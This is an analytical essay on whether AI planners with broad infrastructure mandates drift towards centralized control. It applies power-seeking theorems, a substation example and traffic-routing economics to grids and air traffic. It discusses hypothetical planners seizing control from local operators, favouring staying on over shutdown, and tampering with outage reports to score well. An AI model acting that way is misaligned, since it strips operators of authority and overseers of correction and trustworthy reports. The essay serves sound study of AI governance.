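# Why broad mandates over infrastructure lead AI planners towards centralized control

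## What a broad mandate over infrastructure is, and what AI systems do there now

Most other activity depends on infrastructure such as electricity, water, transport and communications networks. Many separate parties usually run each network. On a power grid, one company decides when to stop a generator for repair, another decides which lines to reinforce, and a town's own utility decides which streets to reconnect first after a storm. A question in AI safety and governance is whether an AI system that plans for the whole network would leave those decisions with these parties or centralize them.

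A planner, as the term is used here, is a system or body that chooses actions for many parts of a network in order to meet a goal. Its mandate is that goal together with the authority it may use to pursue it. A grid company could order its planner to "keep outages as low as possible", or to "propose tomorrow's generation schedule for this region, within these limits, for an operator to approve". The same software might serve for both orders, but the first gives it a much broader mandate. A mandate can be broad or narrow in five ways.

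| Dimension | "Keep outages as low as possible" | "Propose tomorrow's generation schedule" |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | No ceiling: any remaining outage is a reason to do more | A schedule that meets the limits is enough |
| Subject | Whatever bears on outages, from tree-cutting to customers' demand | Which generators run, and at what output |
| Territory | Wherever outages start, neighbouring grids included | One region |
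| Time | No end date | One day |
| Means | No stated limit | A proposal that an operator accepts or rejects |

A broad mandate has no upper limit on its goal, or has few limits on subject, territory, time or means. The outage order is broad in every row. Real mandates tend to be mixed, and a limit in one row does not make up for a missing limit in another. A planner with a modest goal could still black out a city by mistake if it has the credentials for every substation, whereas a planner that can only write reports cannot open a switch, even if its goal is unlimited. An order that states no limit on means still does not make every means available, because legal duties and access permissions bind whoever runs the planner.

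Local operators are the people, firms or public bodies that each decide for one part of the network. An arrangement is central control if one decision-maker can settle what the local operators do, however rarely it does so. Central control is already familiar on power grids, where regional grid operators tell power stations how much to produce. Power concentration is a shift of the ability to make or block decisions from many parties to few, whether the few are people, institutions or AI systems.

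That is a lower bar than some writers on AI risk use. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* starts from a similar idea of power, as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. Its "extreme" case also requires that the actor severely disempower a majority of people, and that the new order become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A planner that took control of maintenance timing from forty utilities would concentrate power but fall far short of that threshold.

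### Who ends up deciding

Discussions of AI and centralization often run together three outcomes that leave different parties in charge.

The AI system itself may hold the power. In that case, it decides what the local operators do, and no person can overrule it in practice, perhaps because nobody else has the access or can react in time, or because switching it off would cause a blackout.

The power may instead go to whoever directs the system. If an obedient planner can run the equipment of forty utilities, so can the ministry, company or vendor that gives it orders, without any malfunction in the AI. Much of what Stead and Hobbs describe fits this case. They point out that heads of state and company leaders have always needed a coalition of officials, officers or board members who could turn on them, and that loyal AI systems could replace that coalition. On a grid, the nearest equivalent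 to the coalition is the control-room engineer who declines an instruction that looks unsafe or improper.

A planner may also reshape the network until a single party, whoever it is, has to control it. It could do this even if it only gave advice. Over ten years, it might recommend closing local control rooms, taking out manual switchgear and running lines closer to their limits than a local crew could manage. Each recommendation might have a sound case on cost and reliability, and the company might accept them all. The town utility could then no longer run the network on its own streets, even though nobody had seized control and even if the company had since replaced the AI with a rival's product. Stead and Hobbs list technological dependency among their forms of entrenchment, including the case where a society depends on AI because the alternatives have disappeared. For systems that only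 recommend, this looks like the most likely of the three routes, and an off switch would do very little to prevent it.

### Why infrastructure is different

A company's bad decisions can disrupt its neighbours more easily on an electricity grid than in most industries. On an alternating-current network, supply has to match demand from second to second, and power flows over every available path in proportions set by physics, regardless of contracts. When a line fails in one company's territory, its load moves at once onto other lines, some of which may belong to neighbours, and can overload them too. So almost any local choice affects a goal set for the whole network.

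Customers also have few substitutes. A household usually cannot switch to a second set of wires or pipes, because duplicating them costs too much. Whoever can cut off the supply therefore has leverage over everyone downstream, even in matters unrelated to the supply. Stead and Hobbs argue that an actor controlling computing capacity or AI services on which governments and critical systems depend could use that control to dictate terms and resist governance. Much the same reasoning applies to power lines and water mains.

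Networks have these features to different degrees. Many towns' water systems are not connected to the next town's, and a traveller can often choose between road, rail and air. Electricity fits the argument best, so examples from the grid may not apply to infrastructure in general.

### The argument in steps

The claim that broad mandates lead AI planners towards central control breaks down into six steps.

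1. Someone gives an AI planner a broad mandate over infrastructure, with a goal that has no ceiling and few limits on means.
2. Because the network is tightly coupled, a planner that could settle every local decision would do better on that goal than one that had to take local decisions as given.
3. The planner has, or can get, the knowledge and computing power to use such control well.
4. A capable planner will find this out and treat control over local operators as an instrumental goal, meaning something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal.
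5. The planner can act on this. It already has the permissions, or it can obtain them, or it can persuade people to grant them, and neither its training nor its overseers stop it.
6. The control lasts, because the people who might take it back have come to depend on it.

A weak version of step 2 is close to a truism. A perfect optimizer with full control does at least as well as one without it, because it can always copy what the local operators would have done. This does not establish how large the gain is, or whether any gain remains once the planner has to work with late and partial information. Step 3 covers those questions, drawing on the long dispute in economics over central planning. AI safety researchers have proved theorems about power-seeking that bear on step 4. Step 5 depends on particular systems and the rules around them, so mathematics alone will not settle it.

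In another version of the chain, people can carry out steps 4 and 5, while the planner aims only to forecast well. A minister or chief executive reads the planner's output, sees that outages would fall if the centre could overrule the utilities, and asks the legislature for that authority. Evidence that AI agents stay within their permissions would weigh heavily against the original version but hardly at all against this one.

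### What utilities use AI for in 2026

According to public accounts, no utility has yet installed the kind of planner assumed in Step 1. Utilities do use a lot of AI, mostly for forecasting, inspection and search. *Electric utilities can use AI to improve service*, from Stanford's Bits & Watts Initiative, a research programme on the grid, describes a private meeting in late 2025 of about 70 executives and engineers from American and European utilities, system operators and technology companies. They named uses including document search, software development, customer service, forecasting, anomaly detection, maintenance inspection and operator support. They agreed that the near-term opportunity is to help engineers and operators work faster, not replace them.

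Utilities in New York use AI to model outages and electricity use, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, and the New York Power Authority has used it to analyse drone data on vegetation. Consolidated Edison, which serves New York City, uses it to spot equipment problems before they affect customers. National Grid has a system that helps free up connection capacity for very large customers.

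Before a power station or data centre can connect to the grid, engineers must work out how it would affect the surrounding network. These interconnection studies influence who gets onto the grid, where, and how soon. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) reports that ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, is working with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for this kind of planning. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes how the US Department of Energy's Genesis Mission is funding tools to speed up these studies, manage grid operations, and support operators in real time. If AI ever helps to redesign a network around a single controller, it will probably start in studies like these rather than in the control room.

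*Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, the most detailed account of AI at a grid operator, comes from a vendor. In it, Khuhro describes software that his company, OATI, built with the California Independent System Operator, which coordinates reliability for much of the western United States. Owners who want to take a generator or line out of service must submit a request. The operator receives more than 500 new generation requests and 200 transmission requests every day, about 3,000 outages are active at any time, and reviewing one day's requests takes staff around 40 hours of work. One AI agent now writes a nightly report that flags anomalies, another answers questions about procedures and cites its sources, and a third monitors critical outages and raises alerts. The system processes more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes, before the reviewers start work. The reviewers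 see the evidence behind each recommendation and make the final decision.

### How much of it acts without approval

In all of the operators' and vendors' own accounts of control rooms, a person stands between the AI and the equipment. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, has a plan for future control rooms, also described by Khuhro, that would extend AI to dispatch, switching and emergency restoration but keep a human in the loop and preserve manual control. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) says it has identified no AI uses that directly affect individual rights or public safety.

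On a larger scale, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a system called SMART in air traffic control. The FAA's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Delivers State-of-the Art Air Traffic Control* says that SMART combines 200 data streams to recommend how to manage airspace and schedule flights. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency extended it to all 22 American en route centres in November 2026, despite congressional concerns about testing and oversight. According to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026), a September pilot around Washington rerouted 180 flights and saved each about ten minutes. The agency says that its specialists validate the recommendations and that controllers have the final say, while the controllers' union says that nobody consulted it on design,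 testing or implementation. Both statements can be true, because local operators can keep their veto over single decisions without having any part in choosing the system that shapes those decisions.

Human approval is also a weak check if reviewers don't look closely at what they approve. At the panel Khuhro describes, someone asked how to catch events that a model misses, and part of the answer was that humans provide a second line of defence. That works only if they still look at what the model did not flag. If a reviewer reads 30 flagged requests and approves the other 470 without reading them, the records will still show 500 approvals. Nothing in Khuhro's account suggests that California's reviewers work this way, but the tool is meant to save staff time, which means spending less time on some part of the work.

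Some filtering tools already make decisions that no person reviews. Eric Swidey, whose company sells decision-making frameworks for AI, gives a hypothetical example in which a security monitor raises 10,000 events a day and an AI tool cuts them to 500, dismissing the other 9,500 by itself. Each dismissal matters little, but this is a truer case of AI acting without approval than most of what happens in a control room.

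AI also acts by itself at the edges of the grid. It is beginning to decide continuously when factories, commercial buildings and batteries generate, store, use or sell electricity, according to the World Economic Forum's *How AI and power systems are rewriting each other's rules* (2026). The article relies on claims by companies that sell such systems. If it is right, though, this part of the trend runs against centralization, since it gives the grid many more decision-makers. How many more depends on who writes the software, because a million batteries that run one vendor's program may make fewer independent decisions than their number suggests. The same article notes that human operators respond in minutes, while AI-enabled systems can respond in milliseconds. At that speed, nobody can approve each action. Protective relays have long tripped circuit breakers in a fraction of a second without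 human approval, but they follow fixed settings that engineers chose in advance and do not search for new ways to reduce outages.

### Tracing what the systems did

Auditors and operators worry more about missing records than about ambitious planners. One expert told Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done, or why. Swidey explains that when a human analyst decides how to handle an alert, they write down the reason, and an auditor can check it years later. By the time an auditor asks about an AI tool's decision, the utility may have retrained the model three times and archived or deleted the training data. Explanations that the software generates afterwards do not record how it reached the decision. Swidey has a commercial interest in this problem,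 but the New York regulators, who do not, also list transparency problems among their concerns, along with hallucinations, misconfiguration and "functional brittleness".

On 17 September 2026 New York's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to file, within 60 days, an inventory of every use of AI in their operations, along with their policies for governing it. The utilities must then report twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). The need for such an order suggests that outsiders could previously see little of how utilities used AI. Federal oversight also has gaps. MeriTalk reported that the Department of Energy's inspector general found the department had no department-wide framework for governing AI. That finding concerns the department's own systems, not those of utilities, but the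 department also funds the Genesis Mission's grid tools.

Poor records make a gradual shift to central control harder to detect. If a utility cannot explain why a tool dismissed an alert last spring, it will struggle to notice that five years of recommendations, each sensible on its own, have moved decisions from its districts to its headquarters.

Measured on the five dimensions, the systems of 2026 are far from an autonomous planner with a broad mandate. Their goals are tasks with an end, such as checking tomorrow's outage requests. Their subjects are narrow, and their means are mostly reports, flags and recommendations. The exception is territory, since California's outage agents cover much of the western grid and SMART covers the whole country's en route airspace. The systems already have the reach of a central planner, but they lack an open-ended goal and the authority to act on it.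 An organization could grant both without building anything new.

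## Theorems about why power helps with many goals

Step 4 of the argument is that a capable planner will treat control over local operators as an instrumental goal. Philosophers and AI researchers have debated a general version of this claim since 2008, mostly with superintelligent systems in mind. Their results are abstract enough to also apply to a power grid planner.

Omohundro (2008, *The basic AI drives*) argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012, *The Superintelligent Will*) thought the word "drives" was misleading because it suggests an inner urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to file tax returns, but people with very different aims file them because not filing causes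 trouble that would interfere with almost any aim.

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Examples include staying in existence and keeping one's present goals. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If both are right, people can predict something about a very capable system even when they know almost nothing about its goals.

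### Power as average achievable value

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a standard model of choice over time, the Markov decision process, with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which determines the next state, perhaps with some randomness. A reward function represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. At 0 the agent looks only one step ahead, and near 1 the distant future matters almost as much as the next step. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

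Power, in this model, is how well the agent could do from a given state s, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy collects from s onwards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of s, because the agent cannot change its current state. The factor in front converts the total to the scale of a single step, so that it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1. A state has high POWER if it is a good starting point for many goals. The definition does not include other agents or what they lose.

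### A substation with four outcomes

Suppose a planner must decide whether to take control of a substation. If it leaves the substation to the local operator, the result is outcome A, which is permanent. If it takes control, it can choose between three other permanent outcomes, B, C and D. An observer who knows nothing about the planner's goal might model the value of each outcome as an independent draw from the same continuous distribution. Each outcome is then equally likely to be the best, so taking control is best with probability 3/4.

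If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, POWER is 1/2 after the planner leaves the substation alone, which is the average of one draw, and 3/4 after it takes control, which is the average of the highest of three draws. A different distribution would change these averages, but control would still be best three times out of four.

Turner and colleagues' symmetry argument does not require values to be drawn independently. Suppose a goal assigns 10 to outcome A, which comes from local operation, and 5, 3 and 1 to outcomes B, C and D, which come from control. This goal favours local operation, but swapping the values of A and B produces one that favours control. Every goal that favours local operation has such a partner, and no two share the same one, so at least half of all the rearrangements favour control. Swapping A with C or D gives two more partners. Of the 24 ways to assign the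 four values to the outcomes, 18 put the highest value under control.

The general theorem applies when the options that follow one action contain a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, and the two sets are suitably separate. For any reward function, at least half of its rearrangements then make the action with more options optimal. The researchers mainly apply this to shutdown. A switched-off system stays in one state forever, while a running system can usually reach many, so most rearrangements favour staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raised the bound for the original paper's toy environment from one half to three quarters, the same fraction as in the substation example.

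Even in this model, more power is not always the better choice. Suppose the local operator will bring about B or C at once if asked, while taking control takes longer but makes B, C and D all possible. Control gives more POWER (3/4 against 2/3, with evenly spread values). But for two thirds of goals the best outcome is B or C, and even a patient planner would get there faster by asking. Turner and colleagues use a counterexample with the same numbers to show that gaining power can delay reaching a goal.

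### When control has a cost, or local control has a value

Now suppose that taking control lowers the value of whichever outcome the planner then picks by c, because of new equipment, legal disputes or the loss of a crew that knows the site. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability that control is still best is 3/4 − c + c⁴/4. If there is no such loss, but an attempt to take control succeeds with probability p and otherwise leads to an outcome worth 0, control is best with probability 3p/4.

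| Change to the example | Probability that control is best |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Control costs 0.1 | 65% |
| Control costs 0.25 | 50% |
| Control costs 0.5 | 27% |
| Half of all attempts fail, with a result worth 0 | 38% |

A cost of about a quarter of the distance between the worst and best possible outcomes is enough to remove the tendency towards control.

The goal itself can also give weight to local control. If the mandate adds a bonus b to outcome A because the operator made the decision, this has the same effect as a penalty b for taking control. With a bonus of 1, the whole range of values, the planner never takes over. Hardware and law determine much of the penalty, but whoever writes the mandate can choose the bonus.

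A bonus of this kind makes sense only if the description of each outcome includes who decided, which "power back by noon" does not. Gallow argues in *Instrumental Divergence* that real agents face what he calls grand-world decisions, in which the description of each outcome includes the choice that led to it. In such decisions, a planner in control can set every switch as the operator would have, but it cannot reproduce the fact that the operator decided. The near-truism behind step 2, that a controller can always do at least as well by copying, therefore holds only for goals that are indifferent to who decides.

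### Three strengths of convergence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much of the claim holds under fewer assumptions. His agent moves through a finite decision tree and maximizes expected utility, the probability-weighted average value of the possible results. It can value final outcomes in any way, whereas Turner and colleagues' agents add up rewards over time. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, he draws them from a distribution that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no range of goals, and almost never produces an agent indifferent to everything.

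He then distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence. A kind of advantage is weakly convergent if such an agent is at least as likely to choose the option that has it as the option that lacks it. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the option that has it, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1. Each definition requires this to hold for every distribution that meets his conditions.

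Tarsney defines power as the ability to bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Power is strictly convergent if one position offers everything another offers and something more. The substation fits this description if a planner in control can also produce A by copying the operator. In the version with independent draws, control is then better with probability 3/4 and equally good with probability 1/4. Tarsney's agent chooses at random between equally good options, so it takes control with probability 7/8. Even a tiny disadvantage to taking control would break the tie in the operator's favour and lower the probability to roughly 3/4.

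Absolute convergence requires that, for every goal, the stronger position allow a better outcome than any the weaker one offers. Extra money or computing power might come close to meeting this condition. An agent offered such power would accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

Tarsney acknowledges that real choices rarely fit either description, because most actions close off some possibilities and open others. He also proves that no complete ranking of options by power could predict, even weakly, what an agent with unknown goals will choose.

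His proof can be applied to a grid. Suppose a storm will cut off exactly one of four districts, and the planner can acquire one of two powers. A veto would let it protect one district of its choice, leaving each of the others with a 1/3 chance of losing supply. Steering would let it raise one district's chance of losing supply to 1/2, leaving each of the others at 1/6. If one district has the only hospital and the planner wants only to keep that district supplied, a veto succeeds for certain and steering succeeds with probability 5/6. If one district is an empty industrial estate and the planner succeeds only if the storm cuts off that district, a veto succeeds with probability 1/3 and steering with probability 1/2. Neither power is greater in a sense that would predict which one a planner with an unknown goal would choose.

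### How close infrastructure comes to absolute power

These gaps matter less for an agent that can come close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can get the outcome it ranks highest, so almost every goal favours having such power, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He expects convergence to be much less predictive where many parties hold power and seeking more is risky.

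How close a planner with control of a whole grid would be to this limit depends on which outcomes its goal covers. If the goal concerns only which customers have electricity this evening, full control of switches and generators would bring the planner fairly close, apart from equipment failures and supply shortages. Outages over the next ten years also depend on storms, budgets, fuel deliveries and repair crews, and the planner would need other people for most of these even if it ran every substation.

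Control of a grid gives power over society mostly through the ability to withhold supply. That is a great deal of leverage, but it is more like the veto in the storm example than the ability to produce any chosen result. An infrastructure planner therefore comes closest to Tarsney's limiting case when its goal concerns the day-to-day operation of the network.

Gaining power in his sense need not reduce anyone else's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to give way to anyone who asks for a different topping, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and will not defer. A planner can likewise widen its options by installing a battery or improving its weather forecasts, without taking a decision away from anyone. The substation example assumes rivalry from the start, because the planner can reach B, C or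 D only by displacing the operator. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they say they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers others, which is the most important step in an argument about central control.

### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's thesis moves from the claim that something would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will pursue it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) calls the first claim Goal Realization and the second Goal Pursuit. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is that agents will pursue such things to a degree that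 would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity if they succeeded. Arguments for existential risk from power-seeking need this last claim, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor Turner and colleagues' theorems establish it.

One of his objections is about how the theorems count outcomes. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same theorem implies that most rearrangements of a goal favour going there. Similarly, in the substation example, suppose a planner that leaves the operator in charge can also choose one of 100 background colours for its status page. If every combination counts as a separate outcome with its own random value, control is best with probability 3/103, or about 3%. This low figure isn't reassuring, because a sensible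 goal would hardly distinguish between the colours. But the 3/4 figure also depends on a judgement about which differences matter, because it assumes that control opens three outcomes worth counting.

Thorstad also argues that we learn little about an agent with a particular goal by considering rearrangements of that goal. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her could in principle have had those values reversed. That doesn't mean the reversal could easily have happened, and listing more crimes the person could have valued doesn't make it more likely. This seems right, and it applies to infrastructure. One rearrangement of "keep outages low" is "keep outages high", which no utility would order and no ordinary training process is likely to produce.

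Gallow uses decision theory to reach a related conclusion. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on its costs and risks and on the alternatives. He says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. He also objects to the assumption that these costs will be low for a very intelligent system, because a cost is something the agent does not want, and so the assumption already includes a claim about the system's desires.

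He then considers an agent whose desires really are random. In a single decision between two acts, with no choices afterwards, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. In the substation example, the agent is therefore more likely to prefer control only because it can choose again afterwards. If taking control instead led to a random draw from B, C and D, with symmetrically distributed values, the probability that it was better would fall from 3/4 to 1/2.

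Gallow does find that an agent with random desires is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance and acts that allow more choices later, and in many decisions is more likely to keep its present desires. He argues that these tendencies are different from a tendency to seek survival or power. For example, an agent biased towards later choices might play Russian roulette repeatedly if each round it survived brought another decision and the safe option ended the game. A tendency towards an act can also leave that act unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion may favour round ones, but they are still unlikely to pick any particular round number.

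### What defenders can reply

Much of Thorstad's case concerns catastrophe, but control of infrastructure can be centralized without one, so the argument about infrastructure does not depend on his third claim. However, showing that power is useful to an AI planner still does not show that the planner would pursue it, and Gallow's points about the drawbacks of seeking power apply to modest takeovers as much as to extreme ones.

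Defenders can also reply that designers may fail to give a system the goal they intend. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but suggest that it may be hard to find one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad himself describes an agent that was rewarded for leaving few visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. A planner rewarded for few reported outages might similarly learn to interfere with the reports. Thorstad answers that the worst examples come from simple systems, and that language models understand what people mean. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused. A chat reply is weak evidence about how a system would behave with working credentials for substations, and experiments on AI agents with such access are more relevant.

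In an earlier version of *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objected that the theorems leave out designers. He argued that people want to know what will happen given designers' choices, and that a result that ignores those choices shows at most that designers should use some judgement. Omohundro's definition of a drive already allows for this, since it describes a tendency that appears when nobody counteracts it. On that reading, the theorems show a risk in leaving a planner's attitude to power unspecified, but provide little information about planners whose designers have addressed it.

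The assumption of optimal behaviour is another weak point. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that most real tasks involve hidden information, which their model leaves out. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory from optimal policies to learned ones. That helps with the optimality problem, but a learned planner still has a particular goal, and Thorstad's point about rearrangements applies to it too.

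Tarsney's more modest reply for defenders is that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, so the exact probability matters less than how much such an agent would sacrifice and risk for power. This is reasonable when the stakes are extreme and the agent's goal is unknown, but a utility choosing a planner for its substations faces lower stakes and knows far more about the planner's goal.

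### What follows for broad mandates

Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligent system will do. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to pursue the goal they gave it. If it is a copy of a human mind, it may inherit that person's motives. The third way is instrumental convergence, which is most useful when the system's goals are unknown. A mandate over infrastructure is written down, so the first way is usually better. Convergence becomes more relevant if training gives the planner a goal different from its mandate, though that goal will probably still be related to the mandate.

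None of the theorems includes breadth of mandate as a variable. They average over goals while holding the situation fixed, so they cannot show that planners with broader mandates seek more control. But some of the five dimensions of breadth correspond to parts of the models.

A limit on means removes options. If the planner cannot get access to the substation, no action in the model leads to B, C or D, whatever its goal. A limit on time has the effect of discounting later rewards more heavily, so a planner whose mandate ends tomorrow would gain little from control that takes a year to set up. In Turner and colleagues' main example, an agent that looks only one step ahead is as likely to choose the branch with fewer options as the one with more, if rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution.

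A ceiling on the goal changes the result considerably. Suppose each of the four outcomes has a 9/10 chance of meeting a reliability standard, and exceeding the standard adds no value. Control is then strictly better only if A fails and at least one of the others passes, which happens about 10% of the time. When A passes, taking control and leaving the operator in charge are tied, so even a tiny penalty for taking control is enough to make the planner leave the operator in charge. Without a ceiling, such ties almost never occur. The ceiling offers less protection if the planner is uncertain about A and aims to make meeting the standard as probable as possible, because it can nearly always find another risk to remove.

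What a mandate omits can also lead a planner to centralize control. Thorstad's 2024 paper describes an early model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares in which an agent divides resources between regions. The agent is willing to drain a region to which it is indifferent, and prefers to do so if the resources yield more elsewhere. Similarly, an order to keep outages low does not specify who runs the substations, so it gives the local operator's authority a value of exactly zero. The planner then has a reason to take over whenever the reduction in outages would outweigh the downsides of doing so. Tarsney notes that random goals would be as likely to include an aversion to power as an attraction to it, but this conclusion does not require averaging over goals. It depends on how far outages would fall if the planner controlled the substations.

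## Why one controller scores better on a system-wide objective

Step 2 of the argument is that a planner that could make every local decision would do better on a network-wide goal than one that had to take those decisions as given. Economists have studied this question in road traffic for about a century, and their simplest example has only two roads.

### Two roads

Suppose everyone in a town has to drive to the same place, and there are two roads. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it, so it takes half an hour if half of them use it and an hour if they all do. The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so drivers who want the quickest trip all take it, and the average journey lasts an hour.

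A planner that could assign drivers to roads would do better than free choice. With a share x of drivers on the narrow road, the average journey takes x·x + (1 − x)·1 = 1 − x + x² hours. The average is lowest, at 3/4 of an hour, when x is 1/2. Half of the drivers then save 30 minutes, and the other half still take an hour. Drivers choosing for themselves don't split this way because moving to the wide road shortens other people's journeys but not their own. An effect like this, which falls on people other than the one making the decision, is called a spillover.

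### How large the gap can get

The price of anarchy is the ratio of the total travel time when drivers choose their own routes to the lowest possible total. In the two-road example it is 4/3. *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2001) proved that it cannot exceed 4/3 in a network of any size or shape if the travel time on each link is a linear function of its traffic.

The proof builds up the best possible routing in two stages. The first stage routes half of the traffic, split between routes in the same proportions as under free choice. With linear travel times, this is the best way to route that half, and its total travel time is at least a quarter of the total under free choice. The second stage adds the other half. Each added driver increases the total by at least the time a journey takes under free choice, so this stage adds at least half of the free-choice total. The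 best routing's total travel time is therefore at least three quarters of the free-choice total.

The theorem assumes that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic, that drivers know the travel times, and that the number of journeys is fixed. The result depends most on the assumption that travel times rise linearly with traffic. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) gives limits on the ratio of about 1.63 when travel times rise with the square of traffic and 1.90 when they rise with the cube. If the narrow road took x¹⁰ hours, the best split would cut the average journey to 17 minutes, while free choice would still give an hour. Roughgarden and Tardos show that the ratio has no upper limit if travel times can rise arbitrarily steeply with traffic.

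The local operators of a power grid are also few and large, unlike drivers. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) covers this case. With linear costs and players who must each send all their traffic along one route, the limit rises to 5/2 if the players have equal amounts of traffic and about 2.62 if they don't. In one example with four players, the total cost is 10 when everyone takes a roundabout route and 4 when everyone takes a direct one. Both arrangements are stable because no player can gain by switching alone, so a coordinator with no power to command could move everyone to the direct routes by suggesting them.

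Measured gaps on real roads are smaller than these limits. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, used data on the daily journeys of thousands of students in Singapore and estimated a ratio between 1.11 and 1.22, which means perfect central routing would save between 10% and 18% of travel time. The gap also depends on how busy the network is. In a model of Sioux Falls, *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) found no gap in light traffic and a gap at intermediate levels, which shrank as traffic became very heavy. But the same paper constructs a three-road network in which the gap never closes.

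### A toll can do the same work

The economist Arthur Pigou published the two-road example in 1920 and proposed taxing the congested road. Suppose drivers choose freely but must pay a toll to use the narrow road, and they dislike the toll as much as half an hour of driving. They use the narrow road until its travel time plus the half hour for the toll equals an hour, which happens when half of them are on it. The average journey falls to 45 minutes, the same as when a controller assigned the routes.

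Roughgarden's general rule is to charge each user of a link for the extra delay they would cause its other users at the best split. Users' free choices will then produce that split. On the narrow road, each driver's delay rises one-for-one with the share of all drivers using it. That share is half at the best split, so the toll is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2.

The toll distributes the gain differently than a command does. Every driver now bears the equivalent of a full hour, either in time alone or in time and money, so drivers are no better off until they get the revenue back. That revenue is worth a quarter of an hour per driver, which is the entire gain.

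A toll also does not require a planner. Frank Knight replied to Pigou in 1924 that a private owner of the congested road would set the efficient price (McDonald 2013, *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*). In the example, an owner who charges t keeps a share 1 − t of the drivers and collects t(1 − t), which is highest at the efficient toll of 1/2. This depends on the wide road staying free. If one firm owned both roads and everyone had to travel, nothing in the model would limit its charges. Whoever sets prices for a whole network can therefore hold a great deal of power, even if users make every choice themselves.

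A badly set toll can also make traffic less efficient. In a model of Zurich with 14,178 trips, *Invariant Price of Anarchy* (2025) found that inefficiency rose with the toll rate at first, then fell at higher rates. The rate at which it peaked depended on the method used to compare costs between groups of road users. Whether a planner scores better than free choice can therefore depend on how much weight its objective gives to each group's delays.

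A planner that can only advise would get part of the gain. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) calculates what a navigation app could achieve if drivers accept routes slightly slower than the fastest. With ten copies of the two-road network in a row, the app can send each driver along one wide road and nine narrow ones. Each route is about 1% slower than the fastest available, but every journey takes 9% less time than under free choice. On a single pair of roads, the same tolerance would save only about 1%, and the full 25% saving would require half of the drivers to accept a route that takes twice as long as the other.

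Another option is to build more capacity, which takes no decisions away from anyone. Roughgarden shows that, in a standard model of queueing delay, doubling the capacity of every link makes letting users choose their own routes at least as good as optimal routing on the original network. However, this may be far too expensive.

So whether the planner takes control of a network that could do better depends on which actions are available to it. If it can only assign routes, it will assign them. If it can also set tolls, and its goal covers only journey times, it has no reason to prefer one method over the other. A small cost of collecting tolls, if the goal counts it, would lead the planner to assign routes, while a small value on drivers' freedom to choose would lead it to set tolls.

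### When a command beats a price

There are sometimes good reasons to prefer commands to prices. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) argues that a central planner with complete knowledge can reach the same result with either, and needs the same information to set the right price as the right quantity. Any advantage of one over the other must therefore come from uncertainty. In one example, an emergency rescue needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them would be inefficient, because some could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price might attract too few aircraft, which would be a disaster.

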